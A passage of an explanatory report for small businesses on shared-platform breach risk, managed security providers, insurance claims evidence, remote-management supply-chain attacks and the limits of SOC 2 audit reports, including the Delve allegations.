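| Chance that all 1,000 are hit in a year | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

On average, 1,000 separate servers that each have a 1% chance of a loss produce ten losses (1,000 × 0.01), and so does a 1% chance of 1,000 losses at once. In the second case the failures are correlated, meaning that when one firm suffers a loss, the others are likely to suffer one too.

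The agency's own risk is 1% in both columns, but a breach would be harder to deal with if 999 other firms had one on the same day, because they would all be calling the vendor's support desk and looking for specialists to read their logs. A local IT company that helped one firm a week could handle ten incidents in a year, but 1,000 would take it 19 years. Sharing does help in one respect, because a single investigation at the vendor can answer many customers' questions, as CrowdStrike's did at Klue.

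Thieves also have more to gain from a shared platform. If 1,000 firms each hold records on 4,000 people, a break-in at their platform yields four million records, which would justify far more effort than a break-in at one firm. The platform can also afford better defences, so its risk may be higher or lower than 1%.

Real incidents usually fall between the two columns. ServiceNow reported that only a subset of its customers was affected, and the Fireworks thefts affected a small share of Notion's workspaces. Sometimes a single stolen credential gives access to a large group. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (2026) describes how one for an IT support company's backup service was used to reach 173 Microsoft 365 tenants.

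Separate servers are not fully independent either, because many firms run the same software. The Hacker News' *Atlassian Data Center Flaw Draws Exploitation Attempts Within Two Hours* (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit a flaw in Atlassian's Data Center products, which customers run themselves, within two hours of the details becoming public. If the agency's office manager read about a flaw like that the next morning, the agency's server could already have been attacked.

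### Whether a small firm would do better alone

The best argument for the platform is that a specialist can repair everyone's system at once. According to TechInformed, after the ServiceNow flaw, hosted customers only had to check that they had the update, while customers who ran the software themselves had to follow separate instructions. Both groups still had to check their logs for signs of earlier access.

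When researchers disclosed serious flaws in the Linux operating system in spring 2026, Acquia, a website hosting company, added protections across the systems that might be affected. Many of its customers' sites use Drupal, a free program for building websites. Acquia (2022) described an arrangement in which Drupal's security team privately warns participating hosts about the most critical flaws, so the hosts can block attacks before the flaws become public. A firm that runs its own site without such a service learns about these flaws at the same time as attackers.

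Specialists may also be better at noticing intruders. Hugging Face reported that it detected and analysed the July break-in largely with its own AI tools, which few small firms could have set up.

But these are mostly vendors' accounts of their own work, and a vendor that handles one threat well can still fail to stop another. In early December 2026, a cyberattack disrupted Acquia's services, and the attackers stole configuration data from customers' environments (Arghire, 2026, *Acquia Data Breach Puts Customer Credentials at Risk*). Acquia urged customers to cancel and replace any credentials stored there. A small firm whose website an outside contractor built years ago may not know which credentials those are.

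The comparison depends on how much the platform lowers the risk. If a small firm running its own server had a 3% chance of a breach each year and the platform cut this to 1%, the average among 1,000 firms would fall from 30 breaches a year to ten. But each year there would be a 1-in-100 chance that all 1,000 were breached together. An owner would be sensible to use the platform, since the firm's own risk falls by two-thirds. Somebody responsible for the whole sector might worry more about all the firms being breached at once.

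Those percentages are invented because no study appears to have compared breach rates between similar small firms with hosted and self-run systems. The closest evidence, the outage study in the review by Rombaldo Junior and colleagues, favoured the cloud. But outage rates do not measure theft, because a system can keep running while somebody copies its data.

News reports are a poor guide to whether platforms are breached more often than small firms' own servers. A breach at Klue or Fireworks affects companies that publish notices and attract journalists, while a break-in at a 15-person firm's office server may never be noticed or reported. Counting headlines would therefore make platforms look more dangerous than they are. A survey could ask small firms where they keep their data and whether they have had a breach, but firms with skilled staff are probably more likely both to run their own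 servers and to notice an intruder. A fair study would need outside specialists to examine a random sample of firms that use platforms and firms that run their own servers, including those that believe they have not been breached.

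## Managed security providers

A small firm that cannot judge its own security can hire a managed security provider, an outside company that configures, monitors or defends its systems. Nearly two-thirds of small UK businesses pay another company to look after their security. The provider can take over much of the work that vendors leave to their customers, but the client must then trust one more company, often one that holds its administrator passwords.

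### What the fee covers

Most contracts cover some combination of five jobs. The provider sets up laptops, accounts and login rules. It installs updates that repair security flaws. It monitors the client's systems by collecting records of logins and of what programs do on each computer. It triages the resulting alerts, which means sorting the real ones from the many false ones. When an alert turns out to be real, it responds, for example by locking an account or cutting a computer off from the network.

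A local IT company with a dozen staff can do the first two jobs in office hours. It can hardly staff analysts overnight, so it may resell a specialist's service for the other three, known as managed detection and response (MDR). MDR usually relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR), which is software on each computer that records activity and flags or blocks anything suspicious. A firm that buys EDR without the analysts has to read the alerts itself.

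The recruitment agency's IT company "watches for alerts", which could mean day and night or only that a technician looks at a dashboard on weekday mornings. The office manager may assume it means day and night.

### One suspicious login

Suppose the agency has bought MDR through its IT company. Early on a Saturday, an attacker using a rented server abroad opens a recruiter's email account with a stolen session. The session is already logged in, so no MFA prompt appears. The times below are invented, but the order of events is typical.

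| Time | What happens | Who decides | What the agency sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The email system accepts the session and records it | Microsoft's software | Nothing |
| 02:12 | Monitoring software flags the unfamiliar network | The MDR company's detection rules | Nothing |
| 02:15 | Triage compares the login with the recruiter's habits | An AI tool, an analyst or both | Nothing |
| 02:25 | The analyst finds a new rule that hides replies about invoices, and concludes that this is an intruder | The analyst | Nothing |
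| 02:30 | The MDR company locks the account and ends its sessions | The analyst, if the contract allows it | A phone call or a locked account |
| Monday | The IT company deletes the rule, resets the password and checks what the intruder read | The IT company | A short report |

AI now does part of the triage at some companies. Huntress advertises an AI agent that investigates every alert alongside its human analysts.

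The contract matters most when an intrusion happens outside office hours, for example at 02:30. If the analyst needs permission to lock an account, and the only contact is an office manager whose phone is off, the intruder may have access until Monday. If the contract grants permission in advance, the analyst will sometimes lock out a recruiter who really is working from abroad, but for an agency of 15 people that is a small drawback.

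The agency would have seen nothing if the analyst had wrongly decided at 02:25 that the recruiter was on holiday, or if the monitoring had been switched off.

### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurers lose money when a policyholder's defences fail, so their claims data should be a better guide to managed detection and response (MDR) than vendors' marketing. The *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), from the US cyber insurer At-Bay, uses more than 6,500 claims and 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one policy in force for one year), according to Infonaligy's *60% of Akira Ransomware Victims Had EDR and Still Got Encrypted*.

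Akira is a criminal group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. In 2025, 60% of its victims in At-Bay's data had a leading EDR product. The victims that avoided encryption all had round-the-clock MDR, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. Two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends, so it is plausible that night-shift analysts prevented encryption.

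But the finding shows only that no victim without MDR avoided encryption. That would still be true if 30 victims had MDR and just three of them avoided it. The 60% figure also needs to be compared with the share of all policyholders that had EDR. If that share was also 60%, EDR made no visible difference to a firm's chance of becoming a victim, but if it was 95%, the firms without EDR were in far more danger. Claims data can also understate the benefit of MDR, because a firm whose provider stopped Akira early enough may never have made a claim.

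At-Bay sells both insurance and MDR. Adam Tyra, its security chief for customers, told Help Net Security that MDR has "no close substitute". He also said that firms not ready for it can get "almost the same level of protection" from effective EDR. The second remark goes against At-Bay's interest in selling MDR, so it deserves some weight.

Sophos, which also sells MDR, reports the largest benefit. In Sophos' *Quantifying ROI*, the research firm Vanson Bourne compared 282 claims from 232 organisations, grouped by the protection each organisation had when attacked.

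| Protection at the time of the attack | Average claim |
|---|---|
| Basic security software on each computer | $3 million |
| EDR or a similar tool that the organisation ran itself | $500,000 |
| MDR | $75,000 |

The average claim was 97.5% lower with MDR than with basic software. All the organisations used MFA, so MFA can't explain the gap. But organisations that pay for MDR are probably better run in other ways, with more reliable backups and fewer forgotten servers. A few huge claims can also distort an average. If each group had about 94 claims, a single claim of $100 million would add more than $1 million to its group's average.

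The study also compares the size of claims, not their frequency, and its data came from a survey of buyers rather than insurers' files. Vanson Bourne (2025) describes what appears to be the same project but reports 400 UK interviews, which doesn't match Sophos's sample size. The study excludes small firms, since every organisation surveyed had at least 50 employees.

An insurer that believed the 97.5% figure would presumably offer a much larger discount than Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized firms. Cowbell gives UK customers 12% off for Sophos's MDR and 8% off for the version they run themselves, according to Sophos's *Optimize Your Cyber Insurance Position*. On a £2,000 premium, MDR would save the agency £80 a year more than the self-run version.

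Discounts also reflect competition and marketing, and premiums have to cover losses that MDR can do little about. Financial fraud made up 30% of claims by At-Bay's policyholders, with an average of $285,000 in stolen funds. MDR may catch an intruder reading invoices, but not a caller who persuades the bookkeeper to make a payment. Another 14% of claims started with a policyholder's vendors or customers, without any security failure in the policyholder's own systems.

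The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from Resilience, another insurer, supports the basic idea behind MDR. Resilience examined its claims from January 2024 to June 2026 and concluded that fast detection and containment affect the outcome far more than the number of attempted attacks. The figures mostly describe mid-size and large companies.

Academics are generally more sceptical. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, reviews research that casts doubt on whether cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage criminals who expect a payout. Its own conclusion is more optimistic. It compares loss ratios, meaning claims as a share of premiums, among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The best-performing quarter of these groups had ratios 29% below the market on average over eight years, and specialist insurers that bundle security services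 with their policies report similarly good results. The paper argues that accurate pricing can't explain such a wide spread. But one of the reasons it gives is careful selection of customers, which can lower an insurer's losses without making any customer safer.

Night-time monitoring very likely reduces damage for some firms, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for a firm of 15 people. An insurer could measure it by giving free managed detection and response (MDR) to a random half of its small policyholders and comparing the two groups' claims two years later.

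Expert Insights' *Cyber Insurers Now Supply Managed Security to 35% of Outsourcing US SMBs* cites figures from the security company ESET on small and medium-sized US firms that outsource any security work. Of these firms, 35% buy it directly from their insurer, compared with 27% that use a traditional IT provider. An insurer that misses an intruder may have to pay the claim, so it has a financial reason to watch carefully. The insurer, which also sets the client's premium, gets a detailed view of the client's weaknesses.

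### Why a quiet year proves little

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't judge its quality even after buying it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and car repair is a standard example. The car runs again, but the owner can't tell whether it needed the new part. Security monitoring is arguably even harder to judge, because often nothing seemed wrong to begin with.

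A year without reported incidents may mean that the provider kept intruders out, that nobody tried hard to get in, or that the provider missed them. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) notes that incidents are technically hard to detect because many, including data breaches, have no immediate tangible effect. For example, a thief can copy the agency's candidate list without removing the original.

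Suppose a good provider's clients have a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, and a bad provider's clients have a 6% chance. An owner starts with no idea which kind they have hired. If every break-in comes to light, a year without one raises the chance that the provider is good from 50% to 51% (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.94)). Five such years raise it only to about 55%.

If the bad provider also misses three-quarters of break-ins, its clients learn of a break-in in only 1.5% of years, less often than the good provider's clients do. A year with no reported break-in is then slight evidence that the provider is bad.

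In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Heller and colleagues (2025) studied how owners and managers deal with this uncertainty by interviewing 21 people in charge of security at Israeli businesses with 6 to 100 employees and surveying another 322. Those who paid for outside help had little contact with it, often once every six months or only when a problem came up. Many preferred a single recommended technician over a larger consultancy, and they agreed to whatever the technician advised.

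One interviewee at a financial firm said of a technician's emails proposing another small monthly charge, "I don't understand but I tell him yes." The charges were only 30 or 50 shekels, so agreeing may have been sensible. But the interviewee had about 300 clients, mostly companies, and needed to log in to their bank accounts. Some clients had given permission to make payments as well as view balances.

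Another interviewee thought staff training was pointless because security is a job for professionals. A third, who runs an IT services business, said clients want to see security people at work before they feel comfortable paying. That rewards providers for visible activity, such as reporting a monthly count of blocked attacks, which gives little indication of how many they missed. Personal recommendations have a similar weakness, because the person who recommends a technician usually can't judge the work either.

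The interviewees were volunteers in one country and may have described their habits too favourably. Chang and colleagues' survey didn't measure trust in technicians, so nobody knows how common this attitude is. But 27% of its respondents rated their own security knowledge at one or two out of ten, and people in that position have little choice but to trust someone else.

### When attackers use the provider's access

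IT companies maintain their clients' computers with remote management software. A technician can install an update on 400 computers at 30 firms from one control panel, and anyone who takes over that panel can do the same.

The best-known case began on 2 July 2021, when a criminal group called REvil exploited flaws in VSA, a remote management program from the company Kaseya, on servers that IT companies ran themselves. The group then used VSA to send ransomware to those companies' clients. Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers, many of them IT companies, and fewer than 1,500 businesses that those customers served. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier of its tills used VSA.

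DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group, had privately reported flaws to Kaseya that April, and Kaseya was still fixing one of them when REvil used it.

Five years later, on 11 November 2026, an intruder sent commands through several IT companies' control panels and installed extra copies of ConnectWise's ScreenConnect, a program that lets technicians see and control clients' computers. The intruder controlled these copies. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports that Huntress counted at least 288 affected computers at 48 organisations. The intruder reached about a third of the computers within ten minutes and all of them within about 90. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that at least six providers were involved.

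Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, an independent developer's add-on that lets other programs control ScreenConnect. The add-on bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and MFA and relied on one shared key. In two versions, the key was blank unless the provider set it, and the add-on accepted a blank key. Most of the installations Huntress reviewed looked legitimate, "usually added for a project and left in place", much like Klue's forgotten GitHub key.

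In *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026), a Huntress spokesperson said early evidence had pointed to other routes, either stolen passwords or hijacked technician sessions.

ConnectWise found the add-on or closely related ones in about 400 providers' environments and disabled them in the environments it hosts, but could not do so on servers that providers run themselves. In its *Latest Advisories* (2026), ConnectWise also told providers not to use ScreenConnect to inspect or clean suspect computers, so they had to find another way to reach clients who needed help. ConnectWise completed its investigation on 16 November, but warned that this "does not establish that individual partner or customer environments are unaffected".

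Some providers had also neglected their own updates. On 8 September, ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect™ 26.6.5 Security Patch* (2026) fixed a flaw that could let files run without permission during a remote session. Three days later, the US government's cyber security agency added it to a list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ConnectWise security advisory (AV26-903)* (2026). The flaw was in the program on each technician's computer, so a provider that updated only its server remained exposed.

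ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026) summarises what Huntress saw next. Between 20 October and 16 November, attackers connected to 42 providers' servers as guests and sent about 688,000 requests to run a file, hoping that a technician with the old program would join the session. When one did, the takeover took about nine seconds. Weeks after the fix was released, some technicians were still using version 22, although the current version was 26. The agency pays its IT company to install updates but can't see whether the company updates its own software.

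In October, intruders had obtained application credentials for a different ConnectWise product, Cloud Backup, which gave them a way into clients' Microsoft 365 tenants. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-aligned group that used an AI agent framework. Burke's *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the attackers made 2,900 login attempts a minute. Dustin Bolander, whose company sells a management platform for Microsoft 365, told Burke that this speed removes "any margin of error" for providers who are weak on the basics.

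ConnectWise shut the backup service down on 17 October and started to restore it on 28 October. A client's backups resumed only after someone, usually its IT provider, had reconnected its tenant, and the provider then had to check that new backups were finishing. If the agency's IT company missed either step, the agency could have been without backups since mid-October and not known. ConnectWise also said it could not tell whether intruders had entered any particular client's tenant, because it has no access to the logs there.

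Many providers do not watch their own suppliers closely. In a OnePoll survey of 350 leaders of managed providers in the UK and Ireland, 55% said their companies had been involved in a supply chain incident, directly or indirectly, and 55% did not monitor supply chain risks continuously, according to Digitalisation World's *CyberSmart's 2026 MSP survey highlights third-party risk concerns*. CyberSmart, which sells risk management to small businesses, commissioned the survey. The 37% of providers that check quarterly could easily miss a 90-minute attack. Of the leaders surveyed, 42% worried about the greater liability that a UK bill would bring.

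The agency would probably still be worse off without its IT company, since nobody else there would install updates or notice a strange login. But it may be safer if one company controls its computers and another monitors them. Huntress saw the November attack partly because its monitoring was separate from the ScreenConnect panels the intruder had taken over.

### Looking after clients' AI tools

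Clients have begun to expect these providers to manage AI risks too. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem*, an opinion piece for managed providers, argues that their biggest AI problem is the public tools that clients' staff use without telling anyone, rather than the assistant the client has bought. A recruiter who pastes 40 CVs into a personal chatbot account leaves no audit trail at the agency, and ordinary security software doesn't prevent this.

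Petri recommends a written policy, a list of approved tools, rules on what data staff may enter, a clean-up of access rights, training, and a process for reviewing incidents. Access rights matter because an assistant that can read everything a recruiter can read will also find a salary file that somebody shared too widely years ago. Newer products can block unapproved AI tools and stop some uploads. They cost about $6 to $8 per user. If that is a monthly price, the agency would pay $1,080 to $1,440 a year for 15 people.

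With such a product on the agency's laptops, the IT company could see which AI sites staff visit and perhaps what they upload, but not what a recruiter types into a chatbot on a personal phone. It also can't see into the AI vendor's systems, so it can't check whether the guardrails work or what happens to uploaded CVs. A tool that inspects uploads may also copy candidates' data to another company.

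Petri accepts that a provider cannot be responsible for every prompt or every business decision made with AI output. If the assistant wrongly summarises a nurse's qualifications, the provider has no reason to notice. Petri's advice to put the division of duties in the contract would protect the agency as well as the provider.

### Checks a client can make

A client can't audit its provider, but it can test a few results without understanding how the provider achieves them.

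- **Restore a file.** The office manager picks a folder, asks the IT company to recover last month's version, and opens the files. This takes an hour or so and tests the whole chain, including whether anyone reconnected the backup service after an outage. The manager should also ask for the date of the last successful backup.
- **Ask for times.** The contract should say how soon an analyst looks at an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and whether the analyst can lock an account without calling first. The provider can show the timestamps from its last real alert. If it has never had one, that is worth asking about too.
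- **Make a test login.** The agency creates an account with no access to candidates' data, and someone outside the IT company signs in to it from an unusual country late at night. One person at the provider should have agreed to the idea beforehand, without knowing the date. The office manager then notes when, or whether, the phone rings.
- **List who can get in.** The IT company should be able to name every remote access tool and add-on it uses on the agency's systems, and remove those it no longer needs. It should also confirm that technicians' own computers have the latest versions. The agency needs an administrator account of its own, in case it has to shut the provider out.

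A single test login is weak evidence, because a provider that notices only half of such logins will pass half the time. It would pass four in a row only about one time in 16, so testing every three months gives the agency much stronger evidence within a year. Four passes would still show only that the provider can catch an obviously suspicious login, and a careful intruder might connect through a server in the recruiter's own city.

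## Audit reports and certificates

The recruitment agency can test its IT company with a planned login from abroad, but it can't run a similar test on the companies behind its database and AI assistant. If the office manager asks one of them for evidence that its controls work, the vendor will probably send a SOC 2 report, which means an outside auditor has at least looked at those controls. The report's value depends on what the auditor looked at, and on who chose and paid the auditor.

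### How accounting firms produce a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2, and only licensed accounting firms can sign the reports. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor chooses the scope. SOC 2 has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory.
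2. The vendor describes its system and lists its controls. AICPA's criteria require it to limit who can log in, for example, but the vendor decides how. It might promise to close the accounts of staff who leave within one working day.
3. The vendor's managers sign a statement that the description is accurate.
4. The accounting firm tests the listed controls by reading records, watching staff at work and asking questions. For the promise about leavers, it might take a list of everyone who left and check 25 of them.
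5. The firm writes its opinion and lists each test with its result. If two of the 25 accounts stayed open for a week, it records an exception.

An auditor qualifies its opinion if the vendor failed to meet a criterion, but it can give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions if it concludes that the vendor met the criteria anyway. Someone who reads only the first pages may therefore never see an exception such as two accounts that stayed open when they should have been closed.

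An accounting firm can also do honest work and still miss failures, because it tests only a sample. If a vendor is late removing access for 4% of the employees who leave, a random sample of 25 leavers will contain no late removals about 36% of the time (0.96²⁵).

Vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant". There is no such certificate, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains, and accountants don't use the word "compliance" in these examinations. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, vendors may share SOC 2 reports only with parties who have "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of the system. An office manager may get a copy after signing a confidentiality agreement, but will struggle to interpret dozens of pages of test results.

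### One date or a whole period

SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type I report, the accounting firm judges whether the vendor had suitable controls in place on a single date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

For example, a Type I examination might confirm that the vendor had scheduled nightly backups. A Type II examination would include checking the records for a sample of nights to see whether the backups ran. A Type I report is reasonable for a young vendor that has no history to test yet, but for the agency's main database, the office manager should ask for Type II.

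Both types describe the past. If the period ended in December and the agency asks in June, the vendor may add a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The vendor writes this letter, and no accountant checks it.

### A clean report and an exposed agency

Suppose the database vendor sends a Type II report for 2025 with a clean opinion and no exceptions. Even if the accounting firm did its job well and everything in the report is true, the agency could be exposed in June 2026 in at least five ways.

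| Detail in the report | What could go wrong at the agency |
|---|---|
| The scope is security only | The vendor can't restore lost records quickly, because nobody examined availability |
| The vendor's hosting company is excluded | The hosting company makes a mistake that this accounting firm never looked for |
| Customers must close old accounts and require MFA | A former recruiter logs in and downloads 4,000 candidates' records |
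| The system description covers the product as it was in 2025 | A new AI search tool, launched in March 2026, shows passport scans to temporary staff |
| The period ended on 31 December | The vendor laid off its security team in February |

Excluding the hosting company is normal, and accountants call it the *carve-out method*. The vendor names the subcontractor and lists the controls it assumes the subcontractor runs, and the accounting firm doesn't test them. Under the rarer *inclusive method*, the firm tests the subcontractor too. Sending a separate accountant to the same data centre for each of Amazon's thousands of customers would be wasteful, and Amazon has its own SOC 2 reports. But somebody then has to read Amazon's report and those of any other excluded companies. The vendor is supposed to do this, and the agency can hardly do it instead.

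Apps that the agency connects itself don't appear among the exclusions. In June 2026, attackers used Klue's stolen tokens to open its customers' Salesforce records. Those customers had connected Klue themselves, and it was not Salesforce's subcontractor, so a SOC 2 report on Salesforce wouldn't ordinarily cover it.

The jobs listed for customers are called *complementary user entity controls*. The accounting firm's opinion assumes that customers do these jobs, but the firm doesn't check. The 2024 Snowflake thefts involved this kind of unchecked control, since the attackers used customers' own passwords on accounts without MFA. Such thefts could happen even if the vendor's audit report showed no problems.

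This list may be the most useful part of the document for a small firm, because the firm can act on it. It is also more specific than a general shared responsibility model. The office manager could turn it into a checklist in an afternoon, though some items would need the IT company's help.

AICPA is trying to make the reports easier to use. In November 2026 it asked for comments on new criteria for how vendors describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better descriptions would help the agency notice that the AI search tool is missing from the report, but not find out whether the tool is safe.

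### The right to audit a data processor

European law gives the agency a right to have its database vendor audited, as well as to request documents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the agency is the *controller* of its candidates' data, because it decides what the data is for, and the vendor is its *processor*. Article 28 requires their contract to oblige the vendor to supply all the information needed to show that it meets its duties under that article. The vendor must also "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections", by the agency or by an auditor the agency appoints. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU.

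The right to audit a vendor has no minimum company size, so even a firm of 15 people has it. In practice, vendors usually meet it by providing a SOC 2 report or similar document and answering questions in writing, as HubSpot does. This is sensible for most customers, because they would learn little about the vendor's controls by visiting its headquarters.

A SOC 2 report doesn't fit Article 28 very well. The AICPA wrote the SOC 2 criteria for customers in general, and an accounting firm that examines only security won't check whether the vendor uses candidates' data solely on the agency's instructions, or deletes it when the contract ends. Article 28 also requires the agency to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees", so the agency has a duty to choose carefully as well as a right to inspect, but few small firms formally review their suppliers.

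### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up, of mass-producing SOC 2 reports that nobody had properly checked. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar reviews. Co-founder Selin Kocalar had claimed more than 1,000 customers in January, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and investors had valued the company at $300 million. Many customers of a company like Delve are software vendors, so a recruitment agency could easily have received a report prepared with Delve's software from one of its vendors without having heard of Delve.

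The accusers write under the name DeepDelver. The main author describes working for a former Delve client and comparing notes with other clients. In *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the group alleges that the company's software offered customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that accounting firms signed them without real checks.

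Part of the evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to reports. DeepDelver counted 575 files, made up of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard. It found the same stock sentence about security software on devices in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, though reports that share a sentence can differ elsewhere. The group separately alleges that customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a chart of key staff, and that Delve copied everything else from a template.

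Another count by the group covers 259 Type II reports. In every report, the auditor concluded that a control for security incidents "could not be tested" because no incidents had been reported, and the same word was missing from that sentence. The files also recorded no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers at any of the 259 companies.

The lack of reported security incidents could be genuine. If 99% of small software companies get through three months without reporting one, there is about a 7% chance that all 259 would (0.99²⁵⁹). The lack of customer departures is much harder to explain. Even if 90% of such companies lost no customers in three months, the chance that all 259 would keep every customer is about 1 in 700 billion. At least some of those conclusions were almost certainly untrue of the companies named in the files.

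Delve denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to customers that human error had made an internal document public, that the document linked to draft reports, and that the customers' real reports were valid. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built partly on "cherry-picked screenshots", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's statement that it is not an auditor and has "never signed an audit report".

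Standard templates could innocently explain some shared wording in a system description. If the files were drafts whose placeholder results auditors later replaced with their own, the 259 identical conclusions prove little about the signed reports. But it is odd for a draft to contain an auditor's results before the auditor has tested anything. DeepDelver alleges that some drafts had final conclusions before the customer had described its system. Investigators could settle much of this by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the accounting firms' working papers.

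DeepDelver is also not neutral. The main author was an unhappy customer who admits that their company gave its own clients false answers about its security and "kept our mouths shut" to win deals. The admission makes parts of the story more believable, since nobody gains by inventing it, but it also shows that the author was willing to mislead people when it was profitable.

| Point | Standing |
|---|---|
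| Links to draft audit reports were publicly accessible | Acknowledged by Kaushik, in an email that DeepDelver reprints |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory | Reported by The Tech; Kocalar called it "parting ways" |
| Delve supplied customers with fabricated evidence | Alleged, and denied by Delve |
| Accounting firms signed conclusions that Delve had written | Alleged, and denied by Delve |

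AICPA, the accountants' professional body, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, though it does not name Delve. It promises action against members if auditors involved broke professional standards, avoided peer review or had no licence. It can also refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants.

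If the allegations are true, the companies that relied on the reports may be legally exposed, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The recruitment agency, as a customer of one of these companies, would have chosen its vendor partly because of a report that the vendor itself believed, and neither would have known that the controls were missing.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the vendor

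Accountants were worried about cheap SOC 2 reports before the accusations against Delve. Journal of Accountancy reported in February 2026 that dozens of companies now sell SOC 2 software, and that some promise results within weeks or even hours. Some of the companies refer customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of such firms, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". A small firm has one report from each vendor, so it can't make this comparison.

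Even before the software existed, accounting firms had a reason to be lenient, because the vendors they audit hire and pay them. If a firm charges a vendor £30,000 for a yearly report and records serious failures, the vendor may hire a more lenient firm the next year, and the strict firm then loses that income for good. The agency would benefit from the strict firm's work, but it pays the firm nothing and can't tell whether the firm was strict or lenient. Software companies that refer customers to accounting firms add to this pressure, because a firm that disappoints one of them could lose hundreds of clients at once.

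AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that such business deals can seriously threaten compliance with the profession's code of conduct. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists warning signs, including any deal that limits an auditor's freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. KPMG, which sells audits, points out that the audited company suffers when its auditor turns out not to have been independent, because the audit report loses credibility.

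Most of these warnings come from firms that charge more than their fast competitors, so they have an interest in making cheap reports look bad. The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 affordable for vendors that would otherwise have no report. Their tools can also improve audits, because an auditor who collects records directly from the vendor's systems doesn't have to rely on screenshots and could presumably check every leaver's account, instead of the 25 covered by an older method.

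The best argument for relying on a shared audit report is that separate audits would cost far more. If a vendor has 5,000 customers and each spends £5,000 on its own audit, they spend £25 million in total. One shared report at £30,000 comes to £6 per customer. The vendor also couldn't host so many audits. If it hosted ten week-long audits at a time, it would need almost ten years to finish them.

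This is a convincing argument for one shared audit, but not for letting the vendor choose the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings retaken as a check. In their 2013 results, these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as meeting the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

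The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of payment alone is unclear. Smoke is also easier to re-measure than the quality of a vendor's security. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can produce false reports and that a different one can produce fewer, without thousands of separate audits.

Accounting firms have some incentive to do honest work. They can lose their licences, and a poor report is worthless to the vendor that paid for it if a demanding customer rejects it. DeepDelver describes some large companies that ticked a box without opening the report, and others that asked for the results of a penetration test that had never happened, which stalled those deals. A vendor that sells only to small firms may never meet a demanding customer.

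### Who checks the accounting firms

The AICPA relies mainly on *peer review*, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. Enrolled firms have a review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Until recently, a reviewer might look at only one of a firm's SOC 2 files, which made it hard to spot a template reused across clients, because a single copy can look fine on its own.

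Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that, under a change AICPA made in May 2026, reviewers should find out how a firm uses outside software and whether its timetables are realistic. If something looks wrong, they will often pull about five reports by different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. If a firm has used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, the work counts as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality system or have outsiders recheck finished reports.

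These are real improvements, but an accounting firm that passed its review in early 2026 might not face the new checks until 2029. The AICPA also writes the standards, represents the accountants and runs the reviews, so it judges its own members.

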